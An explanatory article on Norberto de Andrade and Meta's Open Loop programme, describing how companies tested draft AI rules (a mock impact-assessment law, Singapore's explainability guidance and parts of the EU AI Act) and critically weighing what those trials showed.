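# Norberto de Andrade, Meta's Open Loop and the testing of AI rules with companies

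## Who is Norberto de Andrade, and what is policy prototyping?

Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade is a technology lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. He founded Open Loop while at Meta, the company behind Facebook, where he became Director of AI Policy. Open Loop is a programme in which companies try out rules for AI and other new technologies and report what happened. Some of these rules are existing or draft laws and government guidance. Open Loop and its partners wrote others, including a mock law on AI risk assessment that a group of European firms tried in 2020. After a trial, Open Loop publishes a report with recommendations for policymakers.

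In policy prototyping, the people a rule would bind apply it in a controlled trial, and its drafters then revise it. This is one form of experimental governance, in which policy is made through limited trials and the results are used to shape the rules.

### Career and early writings

Andrade earned his law degree at the University of Lisbon. According to the OECD's profile, *Norberto Andrade*, he worked for ANACOM, the Portuguese communications regulator, as legal policy and international relations manager. He went on to earn a master's degree and a doctorate in law at the European University Institute in Italy, and from 2010 to 2013 he was a scientific officer at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. He then held a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Berkeley. After that, he worked on policy for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser,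 and spent a year working on privacy and public policy at the business software firm Workday.

Norberto de Andrade worked at Meta from 2016 to 2023 and led Open Loop from 2020 to 2024, according to IE Law School's page *Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade*. (His OECD profile still lists an old Meta job title.) At Meta, he set up the global AI policy team and helped shape the company's strategy on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Open Loop later tested a draft of that law with companies. He now runs POLIPRO.AI, a consultancy that advises governments and technology companies on AI policy, and is co-founder and chief strategist of the firm Lexstream. He also directs executive programmes on AI law and governance at IE Law School in Spain.

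His academic work dealt with the future of law well before it dealt with AI. In his doctoral thesis, *The Right to Personal Identity in the Information Age*, defended in February 2012, Gomes de Andrade (2012) set out a right to personal identity separate from the rights to privacy and data protection. It would let people keep several online identities, for instance under pseudonyms, and delete one and start again. He extended it to cases then close to science fiction, such as a possible right to edit or erase one's own memories, because he wanted a legal concept that would fit technologies nobody had built yet.

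The same year, Andrade published a more direct forerunner of Open Loop, *The application of future-oriented technology analysis (FTA) to law* (2012). He complained that law reacts after events and that the few legal studies of the future lacked a proper method. He proposed borrowing methods from professional forecasting, including scenario planning and backcasting, in which planners start from a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there. He thought these tools could help with legal research, law enforcement and the drafting of legislation, though he also discussed the dangers of using them systematically.

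Andrade developed the drafting idea further in *Law, Foresight and Big Data*, a conference paper from his years at the Joint Research Centre. The paper describes three ways lawmakers can picture the future: as a monster that nobody can predict, as a clean slate, or as a "matrix of possibilities". He favoured the third, and wanted legislators to explore the possibilities with computer models and simulations built on large amounts of data.

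Like these papers, Open Loop aimed to learn something about a law's effects before it binds anyone, but it used trials with companies instead of simulations. A simulation can only include behaviour its makers thought to put in. If a compliance officer reads "high risk" in a way the drafters never imagined, a simulation will probably leave that reading out, while a trial with real compliance officers has a fair chance of revealing it.

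### How a trial works

*AI Impact Assessment* (de Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021), the report on Open Loop's first European trial, is the fullest early statement of the method. It defines policy prototyping as a way to test a policy's efficacy "by first implementing it in a controlled environment". De Andrade and Kontschieder start from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who described law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules. On that view, a rule is a means to an end and may fail to achieve it. They write that legislatures debate bills at length but seldom try them out, so a law often comes into force before anyone knows whether it works.

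The remedy comes from product design, where designers build a rough, cheap version of an idea and watch people use it before spending serious money on it. Software companies do much the same in beta testing, when they give an unfinished program to a limited group of users and fix what goes wrong. In policy prototyping, the "user" is whoever would have to obey the rule, which for Open Loop usually means a company. Patients, customers and other people affected by an AI system are not users in this sense.

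Suppose a regulator is considering a rule for online shops that answer customers through an automated assistant. The rule would require these shops to tell customers clearly that the assistant is automated, and to provide a human within a reasonable time if a customer asks for one.

The organisers begin with the rule's goal, which here is that customers know when they are dealing with a machine and can get away from it. They then work backwards to the conditions needed for the rule to achieve that goal, an exercise that evaluators call a theory of change. Open Loop's *How we work* adds that the organisers should at this stage pick out the requirements that look unclear, costly or technically unfeasible. In the shop rule, "clearly" and "reasonable time" are the obvious candidates.

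The organisers then prepare the policy prototype, which is the text to be tested. They can write it from scratch or base it on an existing bill, governance framework or industry guideline. They also prepare a playbook, which gives practical guidance and examples for complying, and a test framework, which sets out how they will judge whether the text meets its goal.

The firms then apply the text to their own products. Suppose ten shops take part. Each writes the notice it thinks the rule requires, decides where to put it, works out how a customer would reach a human, and records how many hours this took. Three bury the notice in the terms and conditions. Five read "reasonable time" as the next working day, and the other five as a few minutes.

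Open Loop collects such answers with techniques from consumer research. Firms in the first European trial filled in weekly surveys and could send comments, recordings, videos and flowcharts through a smartphone app. As far as de Andrade and Kontschieder knew, nobody had gathered feedback on a law that way before.

Finally, the organisers revise the text and send their recommendations to policymakers. For the shops, they might replace "reasonable time" with a number of minutes and put a picture of an acceptable notice in the playbook. Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), the launch announcement that Andrade signed, described this cycle in software terms, with alpha phases to try different regulatory routes and beta phases to refine them before wider release.

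De Andrade and Kontschieder judge a text on three criteria:

- **Understanding.** Do the people bound by the rule know what it requires of them? Clarity matters for compliance, and also for legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law demands.
- **Effectiveness.** Does the rule contribute substantially to its goal? If it does not, they write, lawmakers should not adopt it.
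- **Cost.** What do compliance and oversight take in time and money, and what side effects does the rule have, on innovation or on human rights for example? A policy succeeds only if its goal is worth more than these costs, and the organisers should ask who bears them and whether that is fair.

Of these, effectiveness is by far the hardest to measure. A test with ten shops can show within a few weeks that they misread a word in a rule. Finding out whether customers end up better informed takes longer and requires asking them.

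### Consultation and sandboxes

Governments already use public consultations to hear from companies before they legislate. They publish a draft or a set of questions and invite comments. In a consultation on the shop rule, a trade association would probably say that "reasonable time" is vague. That is useful, but it is an opinion from an organisation with an interest in the outcome, and the regulator would not learn from it that three shops in ten would hide the notice. A prototype produces a record of what firms did, though only in a trial with nothing at stake.

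In *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, a study by Open Loop and the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2023) leave open whether consultations are truly experimental or are token attempts to win outside approval for "preconceived decisions". They say this depends on how early and how often the organisers consult people, how varied the group is, and whether the discussion affects the decision. The same tests apply to policy prototypes, which could also fail them.

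Regulatory sandboxes are easier to confuse with prototyping, since both involve companies, trials and a controlled setting. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises firms while they develop or test a new product, and often relaxes some rules during the trial. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2025) traces the spread of the idea from finance to energy, healthcare, transport, data protection and now AI. If one of the ten shops had built an assistant that could also approve refunds, and was unsure whether consumer law allowed it, a sandbox would let the shop try the assistant with a few hundred customers under the regulator's supervision. The trial would test whether the assistant is safe and lawful, and would leave the law itself unchanged.

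De Andrade and colleagues write that sandboxes, unlike policy prototyping, look at what a technology does and take the policy "for granted". One of their cases is Malta, where the Digital Innovation Authority admits start-ups and small businesses to a two-year residency. An auditor checks the technology repeatedly, and a firm that passes can obtain a certificate to show to investors and users. The participants do not test the regulations. In Open Loop's first trial, by contrast, De Andrade and Kontschieder promised the firms that they would not judge their products or need proprietary information, because the aim was "to evaluate policy, not products or services".

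Sandboxes and policy prototyping overlap, however. Colombia's data protection authority runs a sandbox that helps companies build privacy into AI projects, and it has said it might use the results to propose changes to Colombian law. Privacy Laws & Business' *Sandboxes* defines sandboxes broadly enough to cover trials of "regulatory approaches" as well as products. Andrade treats the two methods as compatible. In a statement for *Norberto de Andrade*, published by the Datasphere Initiative, where he is a senior fellow, he wrote that he wanted to use sandboxes to test both solutions and frameworks for moving data across borders.

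A clearer difference is who can run the exercise. A sandbox needs a regulator, because only a regulator can officially supervise a firm or suspend a rule. A prototype has no legal force, so anyone, including a private company, can organise one by drafting a rule and recruiting companies to test it.

Public bodies also prototype policies. De Andrade and colleagues count as an example the pilot that the US Food and Drug Administration ran from 2017 to 2022 for software that serves as a medical device. The agency tested a scheme that would assess developers' reliability as well as their products, and in return make it less burdensome to update software already on the market. It learned a good deal about how such companies work, but its existing legal powers were too narrow for a broader test. The pilot ended with a report on the legislative changes the scheme would require.

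### Open Loop's launch and organisation

Facebook announced Open Loop on 11 January 2021, when Andrade was the company's Global Policy Lead for Digital and AI Ethics. The first European trial had already finished, and its report came out the same day. A second programme was under way with Singapore's media and digital development authority, its data protection authority, and 12 AI companies from the Asia-Pacific region.

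The company, which renamed itself Meta later that year, started the programme and supports it financially. Facebook also designed and ran the first European trial with the consulting firm Considerati, and the two helped write the mock law. On its page *Privacy progress*, Meta lists Open Loop among the cross-industry initiatives that its privacy and data policy team supports. The team also leads the company's part in public debate on new privacy rules.

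Open Loop's "ideal" programme has four kinds of member. According to *How we work*, policymakers vet the outcomes and offer guidance, academics and think tanks supply expertise, civil society organisations speak for consumers and citizens, and companies do the testing. In practice, the mix of named partners has varied a good deal. Two Estonian ministries and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority joined the programme on the EU AI Act. Other partners included the Inter-American Development Bank in Mexico, an arts university and a policy organisation called The Dialogue in India, and the consulting firm Accenture in the United States. Twin programmes in Brazil and Uruguay, from September 2022 to April 2023, dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies, which help organisations use data without exposing the people it describes.

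Participating firms get training, toolkits, technical help and a chance to be heard by policymakers. At the launch, Facebook published statements from six of the first European participants. All were positive, as is to be expected in a launch announcement. The most concrete came from Evo Pricing, which makes software for pricing and supply decisions. It said the trial had started an internal debate about AI governance three to five years ahead, although the firm normally plans for twelve months.

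Open Loop has continued without Andrade. In September 2024 it began a programme in the United Kingdom to test the AI principles of the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. It asked businesses whether the principles were clear and workable, and reported its findings in February 2025. In 2025 it began a six-month programme with more than 50 Indian companies on how to anonymise data under India's new data protection law, and it planned to publish the findings in early 2026.

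## What happened when companies tried out rules and guidance made for a test?

Open Loop's first completed trial ran in Europe from September to November 2020. Ten young technology firms tried out a mock law that required companies to assess the risks of an AI system before deploying it. The drafters called this an Automated Decision Impact Assessment, or ADIA.

### Where the mock law came from

The idea came from Facebook's response to a white paper on regulating AI that the European Commission published in early 2020. The white paper proposed to treat an AI application as high-risk if both its sector and its use carried significant risks, and to have regulators or outside auditors check such applications before deployment. Facebook replied that these checks could overburden developers and hold back innovation. It proposed that companies assess their own systems instead. The GDPR, the EU's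 data protection law, already requires companies to do a similar Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) for high-risk uses of personal data. Under Facebook's proposal, a company would have to consult the regulator in advance only if it found a high risk it could not reduce. Regulators could act against companies that assessed their systems badly or failed to take reasonable precautions.

Open Loop turned this proposal into a legal text and a playbook. De Andrade and Kontschieder are open about the draft's origin and call it a starting point for experiments, not a legislative proposal. Still, the sponsor was testing its own position in an ongoing argument with the Commission, which is relevant to the trial's main recommendation.

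### The text and the four weeks

Article 4 contained most of the mock law's demands. It placed the duty on the "user", meaning the organisation that deploys a system (now called the deployer). Before deployment, this organisation had to consider the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and carry out a full ADIA if a high risk was likely. A full ADIA was always compulsory if there was possible unfair bias or discrimination, possible loss of control by the people affected, or large-scale use that might affect whole communities.

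The ADIA itself had to contain at least four things:

- a detailed description of the system, its data and its purpose
- an assessment of the quality and representativeness of the training data
- an assessment of the risks to people
- the measures planned against those risks.

If a high risk remained after all this, the deployer had to consult the supervisory authority before going ahead.

Each firm applied the text to one of its own products. In week 1 the firms read the law and explained what they took its terms to mean. They simulated an ADIA in week 2 and commented on the experience in week 3. They received the playbook only in week 4. It contained a ten-step method, a list of values that AI may affect, a classification of harms and examples of precautions. The delay imitated real life, where regulators often publish guidance after a law comes into force. Two of the ten firms, the face-swapping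 app Reface and the translation company Unbabel, took part only in week 1.

### One assessment, worked through

Feedzai makes software to fight financial crime. The model it brought to the trial estimates the risk that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent, and banks use the estimate when deciding whether to accept the applicant. The error to worry about is a false positive, where the model marks an honest applicant as a likely fraudster.

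Suppose 1,000 honest people under 25 and 1,000 honest older people apply, and the model flags 60 of the younger group and 20 of the older. Honest young applicants are three times as likely to be flagged as honest older ones. Article 4 named unfair differences in access to services as a form of bias, so a full ADIA is required.

Feedzai did identify this risk. It said the error rates might differ by age, gender, employment status, postcode and income. It also noted that people without bank accounts cannot get credit and so never get to show that they are creditworthy. Its precautions included auditing for bias every month and choosing the model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness, since equally accurate models can differ a lot in fairness.

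If these measures lowered the 60 to 35, Article 4 gave no way to tell whether that was low enough, and Feedzai pointed out that this might leave deployers too much discretion. Another problem was that the bank had to do the assessment under Article 4, because Feedzai described itself as the developer and the bank as the "user", even though Feedzai had built the model and knew it best.

### What the firms understood, and what they missed

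The firms found the text of the law clear, but only half were confident they could carry out its requirements. Their answers suggest this was partly because they interpreted its terms differently. When asked what "large scale" meant, Unbabel counted words and sentences, Irida Labs counted people passing a camera, and Allegro.ai thought of customers with more than a million labelled data entries. Some firms thought the three compulsory cases were the only ones. Allegro.ai, which supplies tools for building AI, could not find itself among the law's categories of actors and had to assess a hypothetical customer's application instead.

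De Andrade and Kontschieder redrafted Article 4 in response to the feedback. They turned the compulsory cases into examples of high risk and added duties to rate each risk and to explain why the precautions were adequate.

The most interesting finding was that most firms, when working from the law alone, found functional risks but missed structural ones. Functional risks come from how a system is built and runs, such as skewed training data or falling accuracy. Structural risks come from its effects on people and society, such as a loss of personal autonomy. Using the playbook, RiAtlas, whose software classifies patients' health, realised that insurers might use the results to set the terms of individual policies. Evo, the pricing software company, asked for the first time how its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice.

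De Andrade and Kontschieder conclude that lawmakers should specify the risks they have in mind, because a law may be too unclear if applying it takes "moral imagination". That seems right, but the finding also suggests that a company may struggle to see the harm its product does to strangers. If so, clearer drafting would only partly help. No patients or bank customers took part in the assessments, so the trial could not show whether they would have noticed more.

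After reading the playbook, all the firms said they would change their assessments, though a later chapter of the same report has "the overwhelming majority" instead of all. The newly found risks make the firms' answer believable. But there was no comparison group, and by week 4 the firms had been thinking about the subject for three weeks, so some of the improvement might have happened without the playbook.

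De Andrade and Kontschieder also report which of the playbook's ten steps the firms had already taken before they saw it:

| Step | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | 100% |
| 2. Assess how it changes the existing situation | 80% |
| 3. Analyse the root cause of the change | 60% |
| 4. Determine the impact on stakeholders and values | 100% |
| 5. Determine tensions between values | 60% |
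| 6. Determine the probability of harm | 60% |
| 7. Identify possible changes and precautions | 60% |
| 8. Assess the consequences of those precautions | 40% |
| 9. Decide which to adopt | 60% |
| 10. Implement and document | 80% |

Eight firms were left after week 1, and one firm in eight is 12.5%, so no number of them makes exactly 40% or 60%. The figures would fit five respondents, in which case the 40% at step 8 would be two firms. They would also fit eight respondents if someone rounded to the nearest ten. De Andrade and Kontschieder do not give the number of respondents, so it is worth checking before citing the table.

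It is still plausible that firms generally described their products readily but were much less likely to ask whether their precautions would work or cause new problems. The table also fits poorly with the conclusion that firms could formulate precautions, since only 60% had taken step 7.

The firms most often estimated that performing an ADIA would take between 5 and 50 hours, though they had done only a simplified version. All of them would involve both legal and technical staff, and some would hire outside lawyers. De Andrade and Kontschieder saw no sign that the requirement would be too burdensome, partly because many of the firms already carried out DPIAs and could reuse the results. They also write that a comprehensive risk assessment can take from three months to over a year.

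They acknowledge the trial's main limits. It had too few firms for representative numbers and too little time for full assessments. Nobody enforced the requirements, and all the participants were start-ups or growing young companies, so the results may not hold for larger ones. In one chapter they call the law on its own "only partly successful", but in the next they call it successful overall. The more cautious verdict fits the evidence better, because most firms neither rated their risks nor checked whether their precautions had reduced those risks enough.

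### Procedure or prescription?

The report's first recommendation to lawmakers is to "focus on procedure instead of prescription". Under a prescriptive approach, the law lists in advance the uses that automatically make a system high-risk. Under a procedural approach, the law sets out steps for each company to find and reduce its own risks. The ADIA is procedural, and the Commission's white paper was largely prescriptive.

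There is a good case for assessing each AI system's risks instead of relying on a list of sectors. Such a list might put Feedzai's fraud model in the same category as a chatbot that gives a bank's opening hours, while an assessment would show the difference in risk. AI systems also change after release, so a list can go out of date. De Andrade and Kontschieder add that lawmakers could match duties such as human oversight to the risks a company finds, and weigh them against the system's benefits.

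The case for a list is that it does not depend on a company declaring its own product dangerous. If duties follow from the risks a company finds, a company that overlooks a risk also escapes the duties attached to it. Most firms in the trial overlooked structural risks when they had only the law to guide them, even though they were volunteers and had no penalty to fear.

The trial cannot settle the argument, because nobody tested a prescriptive text alongside the procedural one. It shows that small firms can use an ADIA, at least in outline and with guidance, but not that they would do worse under a list-based law. To test that, Open Loop could have given half the firms such a law and had independent reviewers count the risks each group missed. Yet the programme's web summary, *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, presents the trial as evidence that the approach is more adaptable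 and practical than "rigid" ones.

The firms' own preferences also give little support to the case against lists. They most valued the playbook's list of values and classification of harms, and they kept asking for more examples. De Andrade and Kontschieder accept lists as guidance, and in an endnote they allow that listed criteria could create a presumption of high risk, as long as the company's own assessment decides the matter. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests, because both sides accept a list and differ over whether a company may argue that it should not apply to them.

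### Singapore: guidance on explaining AI decisions

Open Loop's Singapore trial, which started before the European one and finished after it, used a text that the government had already issued. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) had published the second edition of their Model AI Governance Framework in January 2020, along with a self-assessment guide. Both are voluntary. From April 2020 to March 2021, Meta and the two agencies tested the passages on transparency and explainability with 12 organisations from the Asia-Pacific region. In his report on the trial, *AI Transparency & Explainability*, Andrade (2022) defines transparency as an outsider's ability to access the algorithm, data or model, and explainability as the ability to understand how a system reaches a given output.

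Most of the 12 participants came through a start-up accelerator that Meta ran with IMDA. Meta itself took part with a Facebook tool for choosing whose posts appear first. Ngee Ann Polytechnic in Singapore brought an enrolment chatbot, and the Indonesian online marketplace Bukalapak brought a feature that scores sellers on how likely they are to be scammers.

Each participant had to build explanations for two scenarios, which specified the explanation's audience, context, purpose and content. In a scenario for Bukalapak, a seller (audience) might complain about a bad score (context), want to contest it (purpose) and need to know how the system reached it (content). Participants first judged the guidance, then chose a technical method for producing the explanation, and finally designed the screen or message to deliver it. As in Europe, they reported through a phone app. Andrade's team again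 judged the guidance on clarity and effectiveness, but replaced cost with "actionability", meaning whether readers could act on the guidance.

The participants found the text clear and even friendly. It also raised awareness, and one company admitted that it had "never really considered AI ethics" before. But they doubted that they could turn it into working features. They asked for ways to measure their progress, examples of failure as well as success, and advice tied to the stages of building an AI product. Similarly, firms in the European test found the text easy enough to read but did not know what to do next. Andrade quotes participants but gives no counts, so we can't tell whether a given complaint came from one participant or ten.

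The building work brought out four trade-offs. Bukalapak's scam score is a convenient way to see them, though the participants raised them more generally:

- **Security.** A full account of the score would help honest sellers, and would also teach scammers how to improve theirs. Some participants doubted this, since an ordinary user needs far less detail than an attacker.
- **Accuracy.** A simpler model is easier to explain but may catch fewer scammers. Andrade notes that researchers dispute whether this trade-off is real.
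- **Intellectual property.** Publishing the source code could give away trade secrets. Several participants, Bukalapak among them, thought explanation should come first where a system seriously affects people's lives or safety.
- **Understanding.** Too much detail can confuse the seller. Bukalapak suggested starting with the simplest explanation and letting people ask for more.

Some designs were concrete. Trabble, which makes hotel check-in software, told guests what conditions the system needed to read an uploaded passport reliably. Halosis, which automates replies for online sellers, let sellers choose between using the virtual assistant and answering customers themselves.

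The plan was to test the explanations on the people they were meant for, but the participants ran short of time and presented drafts and mock-ups at a closing workshop instead. This is the trial's biggest gap, because an explanation succeeds only if its audience understands it. Andrade concedes that the programme underestimated the technical work and that two scenarios per participant were too many, and he recommends one in future.

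Singapore has kept the framework and built on it. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the 2020 edition as voluntary guidance for AI that makes predictions, alongside newer guidance for generative AI and for AI agents. In 2022 IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. According to *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (Yeong, 2022), its technical test for explainability identifies the factors behind a model's output, and the company also shows what it considered when choosing the model. For transparency, the company produces evidence that it has informed the people affected.

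These checks resemble the yardsticks the participants wanted. Andrade writes that the trial helped inform the agencies' continuing work on AI governance, and Yeong, then a senior official at both, wrote a foreword to his report. Neither links a particular check to the trial, and Singapore might well have built the toolkit without the trial. IMDA set up a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, in June 2023 to develop the toolkit with outside contributors, according to NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*. By then the toolkit had technical tests for only three of its eight principles, explainability among them, and relied on process checks for the rest. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* now lists 11 principles.

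### Mexico: a new framework on the same subject

From February to August 2021, Open Loop worked on transparency and explainability again, with 10 Mexican companies that use AI. Meta worked with C Minds, a Mexican organisation, and the Inter-American Development Bank, with support from INAI, Mexico's national institute for transparency and data protection. This time the partners wrote the framework themselves and tested it together with a playbook.

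The results of the Mexican trial came out in August 2023, two years after it had ended. Open Loop's web summary, *AI Transparency & Explainability*, gives recommendations without saying how many companies supported each. It recommends that companies explain briefly and in plain language how their systems reach decisions and what data they process, and that they place these explanations where people already use the product, for instance in notifications. It also says the benefits of explaining should outweigh the cost and effort. The advice is sensible, but the summary does not report what the companies misread or failed to do, which was the most useful part of the European results. It also does not describe Andrade's part in the work, though he led Open Loop at the time.

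The summary mentions no Mexican authority that adopted the framework. The programme has since lost its public partner, INAI, which Mexico dissolved in 2025, moving its data protection work to a government ministry. A constitutional reform reorganised the country's access-to-information system the same year (Alpizar Vázquez, 2025, *Datos abiertos en México*).

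## What did companies find when they tested the EU AI Act and US risk guidance?

In 2022 Open Loop, which had previously tested mock laws and voluntary guidance, began testing parts of the European Commission's draft of the EU AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it. Open Loop worked with two Estonian ministries and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority on the tests.

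The draft put its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the draft, "user" meant the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software.

### The first phase

Over three weeks in June and July 2022, 62 people from 53 companies answered questions in a closed online forum. Andrade ran the exercise with Antonella Zarra, who managed AI policy programmes at Meta. Andrade and Zarra (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that 42 of the companies had fewer than 50 employees and only four had more than 250. Most joined after a personal invitation. In return for taking part, the companies got publicity and sessions with Meta's AI researchers, and Meta offered advertising credits to some of those that went on to the second phase.

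The tasks covered six articles of the draft: Article 3 (definitions), Article 9 (risk management), Article 10 (data), Article 11 (technical documentation), Article 13 (transparency) and Article 14 (human oversight). An optional task covered regulatory sandboxes. Participants read an extract, answered multiple-choice questions, and discussed open questions and invented cases, while moderators asked them to explain their answers.

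This was a lighter test than the ADIA trial, in which firms carried out a simplified assessment. To find out whether companies could draw up the technical documentation, for example, Andrade and Zarra asked them how confident they felt but did not have them write any. The results are therefore mostly opinions about the text, and the exercise was closer to a well-organised consultation than the word "prototyping" suggests.

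Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that companies may misjudge their own ability to comply, and that those facing a new law may be biased against it. But at least five participants sold AI governance tools, so they stood to gain customers from a demanding law.

Most participants found most of the provisions clear and feasible, and the complaints were about particular words and missing guidance.

### Providers and users

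Twenty-three of 49 respondents chose "provider" alone as their role under Article 3, nine chose both "provider" and "user", and only one chose "user" alone. Andrade and Zarra conclude that the definitions are clear, but they did not check whether respondents had picked the right role. In the ADIA trial, firms had called a text clear and then interpreted it differently.

The line between providers and users looked less clear in practice. Of 48 respondents, 45% disagreed that the two are always easy to tell apart. Andrade and Zarra later write that "most" participants saw the roles as overlapping, which goes further than that figure. One reason is that AI companies build on each other's work. LearnerShape, an education company, relied on models that others had developed, so it seemed to be both a user of those models and the provider of its own product.

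Customers can also help make the product. In one hypothetical case, a company sold a machine learning model to a hospital. Most respondents called the company the provider and the hospital the user, but some said these roles could change if the hospital supplied new training data or built the model into its own system. The discussion also showed that the draft's list of roles left out the doctor who operates the system and the patient whose treatment depends on it.

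In a second case, an online retailer hires a consulting firm to build a model that selects job applicants. The consultants train it with an open-source framework from a "social technology company", using data from a marketing firm, and the model is biased against women. Respondents most often held the retailer liable, then the consultants, and some blamed the data supplier. Few blamed the company that made the framework. Meta, the sponsor, had developed a framework of this kind, PyTorch, so it had a stake in the answer.

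### Risks and data

Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to assess "known and foreseeable" risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most of the 45 respondents said they understood the phrase, and a majority felt somewhat confident that they could foresee risks and misuse. But many said they could not know what customers would do, especially when their software was built into someone else's product. Credo AI, one of the governance firms, asked who had to be able to foresee a risk, since a regulator and a data scientist would expect different problems.

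Andrade and Zarra then described a face-matching system built for the police, which its investors and clients ended up using on dates and at parties. Respondents generally thought its maker could have foreseen this, though that is easier to say in hindsight. They were much less sure they could foresee how their own products would be used.

Most respondents also said they would assess the risks of a system that the law did not class as high-risk. Their answers did not commit them to doing so, and one participant doubted that voluntary assessments would be formal or well resourced.

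When participants gave examples of risks, they tended to name causes, such as biased data or a model that becomes less accurate over time, and say little about the effects on people. The firms in the ADIA trial also tended to overlook these effects when they worked from the law alone. At least 43 of the 53 companies had not been in that trial, so this is one of the better-supported findings of Open Loop's European work.

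Respondents objected most strongly to Article 10, which required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. They thought they could meet the first two requirements but called the other two unrealistic. Evo, the pricing software company from the ADIA trial, said that no data set is ever free of errors and complete. Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, pointed out that data can be complete for one setting and unsuitable for another.

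If a firm trained a recruitment model on 10,000 old applications and 30 of them contained a wrong date of birth, the draft, read literally, would make the data set unlawful, even if the mistakes had no effect on the model. The European Parliament was already working on a softer version, which required data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" and as complete as possible. Compliance would then depend on whether the firm had made a proper effort to find and correct such mistakes.

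Andrade and Zarra also showed the participants this version. Some saw a slight improvement, but others asked how anyone would measure the best possible effort. Andrade and Zarra warn that the absolute wording would in effect make it impossible to provide high-risk AI in Europe. Their warning assumes that regulators would enforce the words literally, and a forum of companies could not show that they would.

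### Documentation, explanations and oversight

Article 11 required providers to document how they had built a system and how it worked, so that someone else could check it. An annex listed in detail what the documentation had to include. Respondents were generally confident that they could describe their systems, but they expected it to take a lot of work. They were evenly split on whether they understood how much detail to give about the development process. One item required illustrations of a product's external features and internal layout, which puzzled companies that make only software. Other companies pointed out that they could not describe the training data of a model they had bought from another firm.

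Open Loop announced that participants had commented on clarity, feasibility and cost-effectiveness. But Andrade and Zarra give no estimate of hours or money, so it is hard to judge the burden. They worry that the documents could become a "paper tiger" if regulators lack the staff to read them.

The participants wanted templates, measures and clearer guidance. From this Andrade and Zarra tentatively conclude that the draft was too prescriptive, because each detailed requirement raises new questions that need detailed guidance of their own. The ADIA trial gives a reason to doubt this, since its mock law was much more abstract and those firms also asked for examples and guidance. Small companies may need help with any new law, whether it is detailed or general.

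In the 2022 report, participants complained about the workload and questioned the need for some of it, but its authors made the broader case against prescriptive law themselves. By March 2023 the argument had become firmer. In *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, a post on Meta's website, Andrade and Zarra write that the participants "warned against" overly detailed rules.

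On transparency, most of the 37 respondents felt at least somewhat confident that they could make a system's output understandable to its users, but a substantial minority did not. Participants raised some of the same trade-offs as those in Singapore, and also feared that customers would ignore the instructions. *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes* (Fuelle, 2023), an account of Credo AI's part in the programme, adds that some explanations make people more confident in a model even when its results are wrong.

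On human oversight, the draft Act blurred the difference between people who use an AI system and people who oversee it. Participants thought that a doctor or judge should be able to use a system with little technical skill, but that the person overseeing a high-risk system would need at least average skill, and often more. A doctor might need to know why the system flagged one patient, while someone who manages the hospital's AI risks would need to know how often it is wrong and for which groups. Andrade and Zarra recommend that the Act distinguish these audiences more clearly.

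Almost everyone who did the optional task liked the idea of regulatory sandboxes and was willing to join one. They wanted cooperation with the regulator, openness about everyone's intentions, legal certainty and protection from enforcement. The language technology company Translated asked for the regulator to give binding opinions on precisely written questions.

### Four more reports in 2023

Open Loop published four further reports on the Act in 2023. Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the programme's web page, gives their main results:

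- **AI actors.** The report proposes a different list of roles, to reflect more accurately how companies build and supply AI together.
- **Sandboxes.** A sandbox needs clear goals, technical expertise and transparency if it is to help with both innovation and compliance.
- **Risk and transparency.** Providers should write their instructions in modules, and should have several options for documenting how they developed a system.
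- **Notices to users.** Companies should design notices around the people who read them, and tell them more about how the AI reaches decisions.

These are reasonable proposals, but the summaries give no response figures, so they do not show how strongly the participants supported each one.

### Did the final Act follow the recommendations?

Open Loop says the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations, and names four areas: clearer definitions, guidance on implementation, duties that depend on the level of risk, and sandboxes. But more than a year before the test, the Commission's draft already tied duties to risk and, as Marcelin (2026) notes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, introduced AI sandboxes. The presence of these two in the final Act is therefore no sign of Open Loop's influence.

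A comparison of the texts gives a more useful picture:

| Subject | 2021 draft | Open Loop's 2022 recommendation | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for high-risk systems | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | Revise "error free" and "complete" | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete |
| Organisation using a system | "User" | Revise or expand the list of roles, or describe better how they interact | "Deployer", with almost the same definition |
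| Technical documentation | A detailed list of contents | Guidance, templates and measures | A detailed list, plus a simplified form for small firms |
| Sandboxes | Optional for member states | Legal certainty, guidance and protection from enforcement | Compulsory for member states; no fines under the Act for participants who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith |

The Act's rules on data moved in the direction Open Loop wanted, but Open Loop was supporting a change already under way. Parliament's softer wording already existed when the participants discussed it, and Andrade and Zarra credit Parliament with it in both the 2022 report and the 2023 post.

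Some participants in the test took "user" to mean the patient or another person affected by the system, and the change to "deployer" removes that confusion. It does much less about the main complaint, because the Act has no category for companies that produce a system together. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors, which are the draft's four roles with "user" renamed.

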